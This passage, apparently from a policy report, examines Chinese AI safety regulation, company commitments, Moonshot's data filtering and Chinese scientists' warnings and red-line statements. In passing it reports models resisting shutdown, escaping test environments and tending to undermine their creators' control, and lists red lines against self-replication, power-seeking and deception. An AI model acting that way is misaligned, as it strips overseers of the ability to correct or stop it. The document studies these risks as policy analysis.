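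A general AI law could change much more. On 3 November 2026, according to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Those standards could cover work inside laboratories, which the Interim Measures do not. The State Council had already put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, so an announcement alone is weak evidence that one will pass.

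Chinese regulators do move quickly on some AI risks. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports a 2026 ban on AI partners for minors, which has little to do with political speech or extinction. A major state-affiliated think tank has given a reason for waiting on the extreme risks. According to AI Safety in China, it accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Framework 3.0 includes cases of models resisting shutdown, which make that ranking look out of date.

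### What companies have promised and published

In the December 2024 pledge, the 17 companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including for alignment with human intentions. Five more companies joined the updated version in July 2025, which added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse.

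Companies have published much less than they promised. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed an international pledge in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the three has done so, although eight of the twenty signatories worldwide had failed too. They also cite a Concordia survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Private testing may be more common. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills without releasing the results.

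State bodies have also published little about extreme risks from their own tests. One government think tank's safety benchmark covers power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but in the results the think tank published in May 2025, ChinAI found only figures on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

Some of this silence reflects companies' day-to-day concerns. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, people in China's AI industry think mainly about chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright.

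### The American comparison

American companies had few legal duties on catastrophic risk until recently, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. They must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Both are mainly transparency laws, and neither requires a model to pass a government test before release.

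So China's lack of such duties doesn't prove that its officials are indifferent. The same reasoning would imply that American officials were indifferent until 2026 and that most of them still are. But the US government would have to build an approval system before it could make companies pass a test for dangerous capabilities, while China already has one. Adding such tests would therefore take the CAC much less work, and it hasn't added them.

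Zhang and colleagues propose this addition. They want China to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to specific safeguards if its model reaches them. A company would submit its policy with the documents it already has to keep, and its model would be tested for catastrophic risk alongside the existing 31. They suggest starting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test suite. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of and that companies might be too lenient with themselves. The proposal would still leave out models that a company never releases.

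### Open weights and Moonshot's filter

China's leading developers often release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that a developer can't fix every copy. The government has still generally supported open release, and Concordia AI judged in October 2026 that China's new AI export controls would not end it. The government's support for open release matters more now that Chinese models, too, have escaped from test environments.

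Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. This safeguard is harder to undo than trained refusals, which can be removed with fairly little additional training, because someone would have to teach the model the missing knowledge. The Next Web reported that the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above the previous model's 33 percent.

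This is a clear case of a Chinese company accepting a less capable model to reduce misuse, and no known rule required it to. The loss in capability was modest, since the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. China's security officials also have their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks, so the case doesn't distinguish concern about regime stability from concern about catastrophic risk as clearly as a biology filter would have. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

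## What Chinese scientists say and whether the state listens

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have asked that developers be required to prove to regulators that an advanced model won't copy itself, deceive people or help build weapons. The CAC has not imposed this kind of duty. Several of these scientists also advise the government, so if Chinese officials have come to fear a catastrophe, the scientists are probably part of the reason.

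### Who they are and where they differ

Andrew Yao (姚期智) has the most prestige. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and dean of the College of AI at Tsinghua University. In 2024 Xi sent him a public letter of praise. That July Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech and counts Yao among the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe risks. In 2026, according to Tsinghua University, he named three dangers from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and "cognitive erosion".

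Xue Lan (薛澜), a policy scholar, is probably the closest of the group to government. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council. In May 2024 he co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In March 2024 he said that a superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and in April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to make one safe enough, according to MIRI.

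Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) is a former president of Baidu and now heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. His standing comes more from industry than from government posts. In October 2023 he helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. He signed the first meeting's statement, which warned that uncontrolled frontier AI development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity".

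The four stress different things. Zeng talks most about superintelligence, Yao worries about malicious people as well as AI itself, and Xue usually focuses on institutions. At the same April 2026 event as Zeng, Xue complained that existing AI agreements were too fragmented.

Other prominent scientists disagree about remedies. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Logogram's blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen (周伯文), who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks safety should improve as fast as capability, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing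 models for dangerous abilities.

In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo (张钹), one of the founders of AI research in China, dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons and pointed to deepfake fraud as the danger already present. But he also said that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress some dangers.

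### What they have signed

The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, the day before the Bletchley summit. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed the statement. They wanted governments to define red lines and to be able to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release. China's Interim Measures don't apply during training.

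In March 2024 a larger group met in Beijing and wrote the red lines down. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* and the organisers' summary of it name five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
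- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive its creators

Xue signed this time, as did the chief executive of Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance and Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. The scientists then presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account. Their enthusiasm at a private meeting was not a commitment, and China has not made the list binding.

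In Venice in September 2024, the signers called AI safety a "global public good". They asked states to agree on how to handle AI emergencies, require developers to show that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, and fund independent research into how to verify this. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, presents these proposals and the idea of denying market access to those who break global standards. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu signed, as did Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

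Earlier statements had mostly described future dangers, but at the Shanghai meeting of July 2025 the signers wrote that some existing systems could undermine their creators' efforts to control them and had shown a tendency to do so. They asked for compulsory safety evaluations, an international body to help verify red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Fu among the signers, but not Zeng. It also lists Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Wei's signature is better evidence of influence than another professor's would be, because CAICT is a state think tank that evaluates models and helps set standards.

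Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also attended the fifth meeting, in London in 2026. The scientists there called on states to recognise the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

### How far to believe them

People who sign IDAIS statements aren't a random sample of Chinese scientists. The organisers want to reduce extreme risks and will naturally invite people who share that aim, and signing alongside Geoffrey Hinton brings prestige. The blog Logogram accepts that some Chinese experts may talk about safety largely to be seen as some of the world's farsighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. But most of the blog's sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they are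 unlikely to have been meant to fool foreigners.

Some of the worry also dates back to 2015, when Huang wrote about a "superbrain" that could improve itself. He was hopeful, but he admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AGI. Logogram finds the paper muddled, but it appeared before ChatGPT and before any government held a summit on the subject.

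A harder problem is that nobody in China can say everything they think in public. According to Logogram, sensible experts avoid contradicting the Party, and some repeat messages on instruction, but they have considerable freedom until the leadership settles its opinion. So the date of a warning matters a good deal. Zeng spoke of extinction three years before Xi's Shanghai speech, when there was no official line for him to repeat. A scientist who started talking about "loss of control" after July 2026 might just be following Xi.

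Limits on speech probably also affect which risks Chinese scientists discuss. A scientist could hardly say that the Party's own use of AI is the main danger, but can talk fairly safely about AI escaping human control. Their statements may therefore give extreme risks more prominence than a free debate would.

So the best-known scientists probably mean what they say, but their signatures can't show how many colleagues agree, which only a survey of ordinary researchers could do. Counting alarming words wouldn't help much. For example, in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a June 2026 report from Fudan University, Yang, Chen and colleagues called the risk from superintelligence "existential", but they are mainly concerned with how superintelligence would transform human existence. They propose a kind of ethical contract between people and machines as a remedy.

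### Concordia AI and the Shanghai framework

Concordia AI has done more than anyone else to bring these views to foreign readers. In a 2024 podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia named three motives behind Chinese AI policy: social stability and content control, economic growth, and "genuine concern" about safety, which Ng thought outsiders often overlooked. Ng's main evidence was the summary of an April 2023 Politburo meeting, which told officials to value the development of AGI but also to guard against its risks. The summary shows that top leaders took an early interest in AI risks, but not which risks concerned them. Ng also tied the concern to national security and the safety of the Chinese people, so even in this account it was not purely about extinction.

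Concordia is an interested party. It depends on goodwill in both Beijing and the West, so it has reason to stress what the two agree on. Its founder, Brian Tse, told the Carnegie Council that the first edition of its *State of AI Safety in China*, in October 2023, was meant to encourage international cooperation. Concordia had also argued publicly for inviting China to Bletchley, and it consulted experts and supporters in China before publishing. Tse later signed the Shanghai statement.

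Still, Concordia reports findings that don't help its case. Ng said that Chinese companies had been more passive than Western ones about frontier risks, and that regulators weren't using the algorithm registry to address such risks. Concordia's 2025 edition, released at that year's World AI Conference, covers May 2024 to June 2025.

At the same conference, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference, describes the framework's red lines, which a model must not cross, and its early warning indicators, which should show when a model is getting close. Both cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs without human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems. For a companion technical report,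 researchers tested 18 leading models against them.

The framework is close to what a regulator worried about catastrophe would ask for. Manipulation is the only item resembling what the CAC usually regulates. The framework assesses a model by what it can do, whereas the 31 risks in the national standard mostly concern the content it generates. A state-backed laboratory wrote the framework, so the state is at least paying people to work on the problem. But it is a guideline that no developer has to use.

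### How advice reaches officials

Xue offers the best example of experts' words reaching China's leaders. He chaired the science ministry committee that called for human control of AI in 2021, a call Xi later echoed in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi's drafters may have had other sources, since "controllable" was already a stock word in Chinese technology policy, but experts had written the principle down before Xi endorsed it.

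Scientists also lecture to the Politburo. Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed its members on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the World AI Conference that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before. Outsiders have seen only an official summary of the April session, so it is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's discussion of the Shanghai speech that by January 2026 Xi was talking about loss of control, at a later Politburo session on future technologies in general.

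Influence on standards is harder to trace. TC260's first framework covered power-seeking AI six months after the Beijing red lines did, but TC260 had already included a clause on long-term risks in its February 2024 document, a month before the Beijing meeting. The drafters and the scientists may just have been reading the same research. CAICT is a more plausible channel. Its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned in July 2025 that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and TC260 added similar warnings to its framework that September. But two months is a short time to persuade a standards committee, and Yu may have already known what TC260 planned to add.

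Party newspapers give scientists a much larger audience. On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a dialogue between Zeng and one of its commentators, Peng Fei, on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng had spent years warning that such systems could end humanity, and the editors chose him to explain the subject to Chinese readers. The dialogue appeared six months before Xi's Shanghai speech and ten months before the *Qiushi* essay. Its publication shows that the Party was willing to have the subject discussed, but not that it agreed with Zeng.

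Views also soften when experts have to agree on a text with companies and state bodies. In March 2026, Zeng chaired a meeting to plan a report for the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, and Xue attended as an adviser (World Internet Conference, 2026). The report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), came out in November. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge, but everyone in the writing group belonged to a Chinese institution, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and CAICT. The report describes crime and misuse, unreliable information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks. It calls for "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic and existential risks, on the grounds that too little is known about what could trigger them.

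That ranking is far less alarming than Zeng's own speeches. The paper doesn't dismiss the risk, since it calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and keep a way to shut systems down. But an official who read only the ranking could reasonably conclude that the risk of extinction can be dealt with later.

### An institute for talking to foreigners

In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, America and other countries. The network includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Yao, Xue and Zeng helped build it.

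Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They concluded that the experts behind it were genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions. CnAISDA's setup fits that motive. As of June 2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own and a website only in English, and it tested no models, although some of its members did. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

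CnAISDA's founding document is more direct than its structure would suggest. It calls for early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese version also refers to risks to human survival. Both versions call for joint action against false information, and the English one adds the manipulation of public opinion. Like most official texts, the document covers both catastrophic risk and regime stability.

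Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The results were mixed. CnAISDA ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, and an official from China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed that it had government support. But the published summary of Premier Li Qiang's speech was much like the previous year's, and the conference's action plan included proposals to test for safety and share information about threats without naming anyone to carry them out. Hinton met a vice-minister, and he and Yao met the Shanghai Party secretary, who sits on the Politburo. It isn't clear from the official accounts which risks they discussed at those meetings.

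Xi's speech at the following year's conference was a much stronger signal, but specialists disagree about how much of it came from the scientists. Arcesati writes in DigiChina that it is unclear whether China's leaders share safety researchers' worry that an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers two other reasons for the change. Chinese models are now close to the frontier, so China has to deal with their flaws, and a country that wants to lead on AI abroad has to show that it takes other countries' fears seriously. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.
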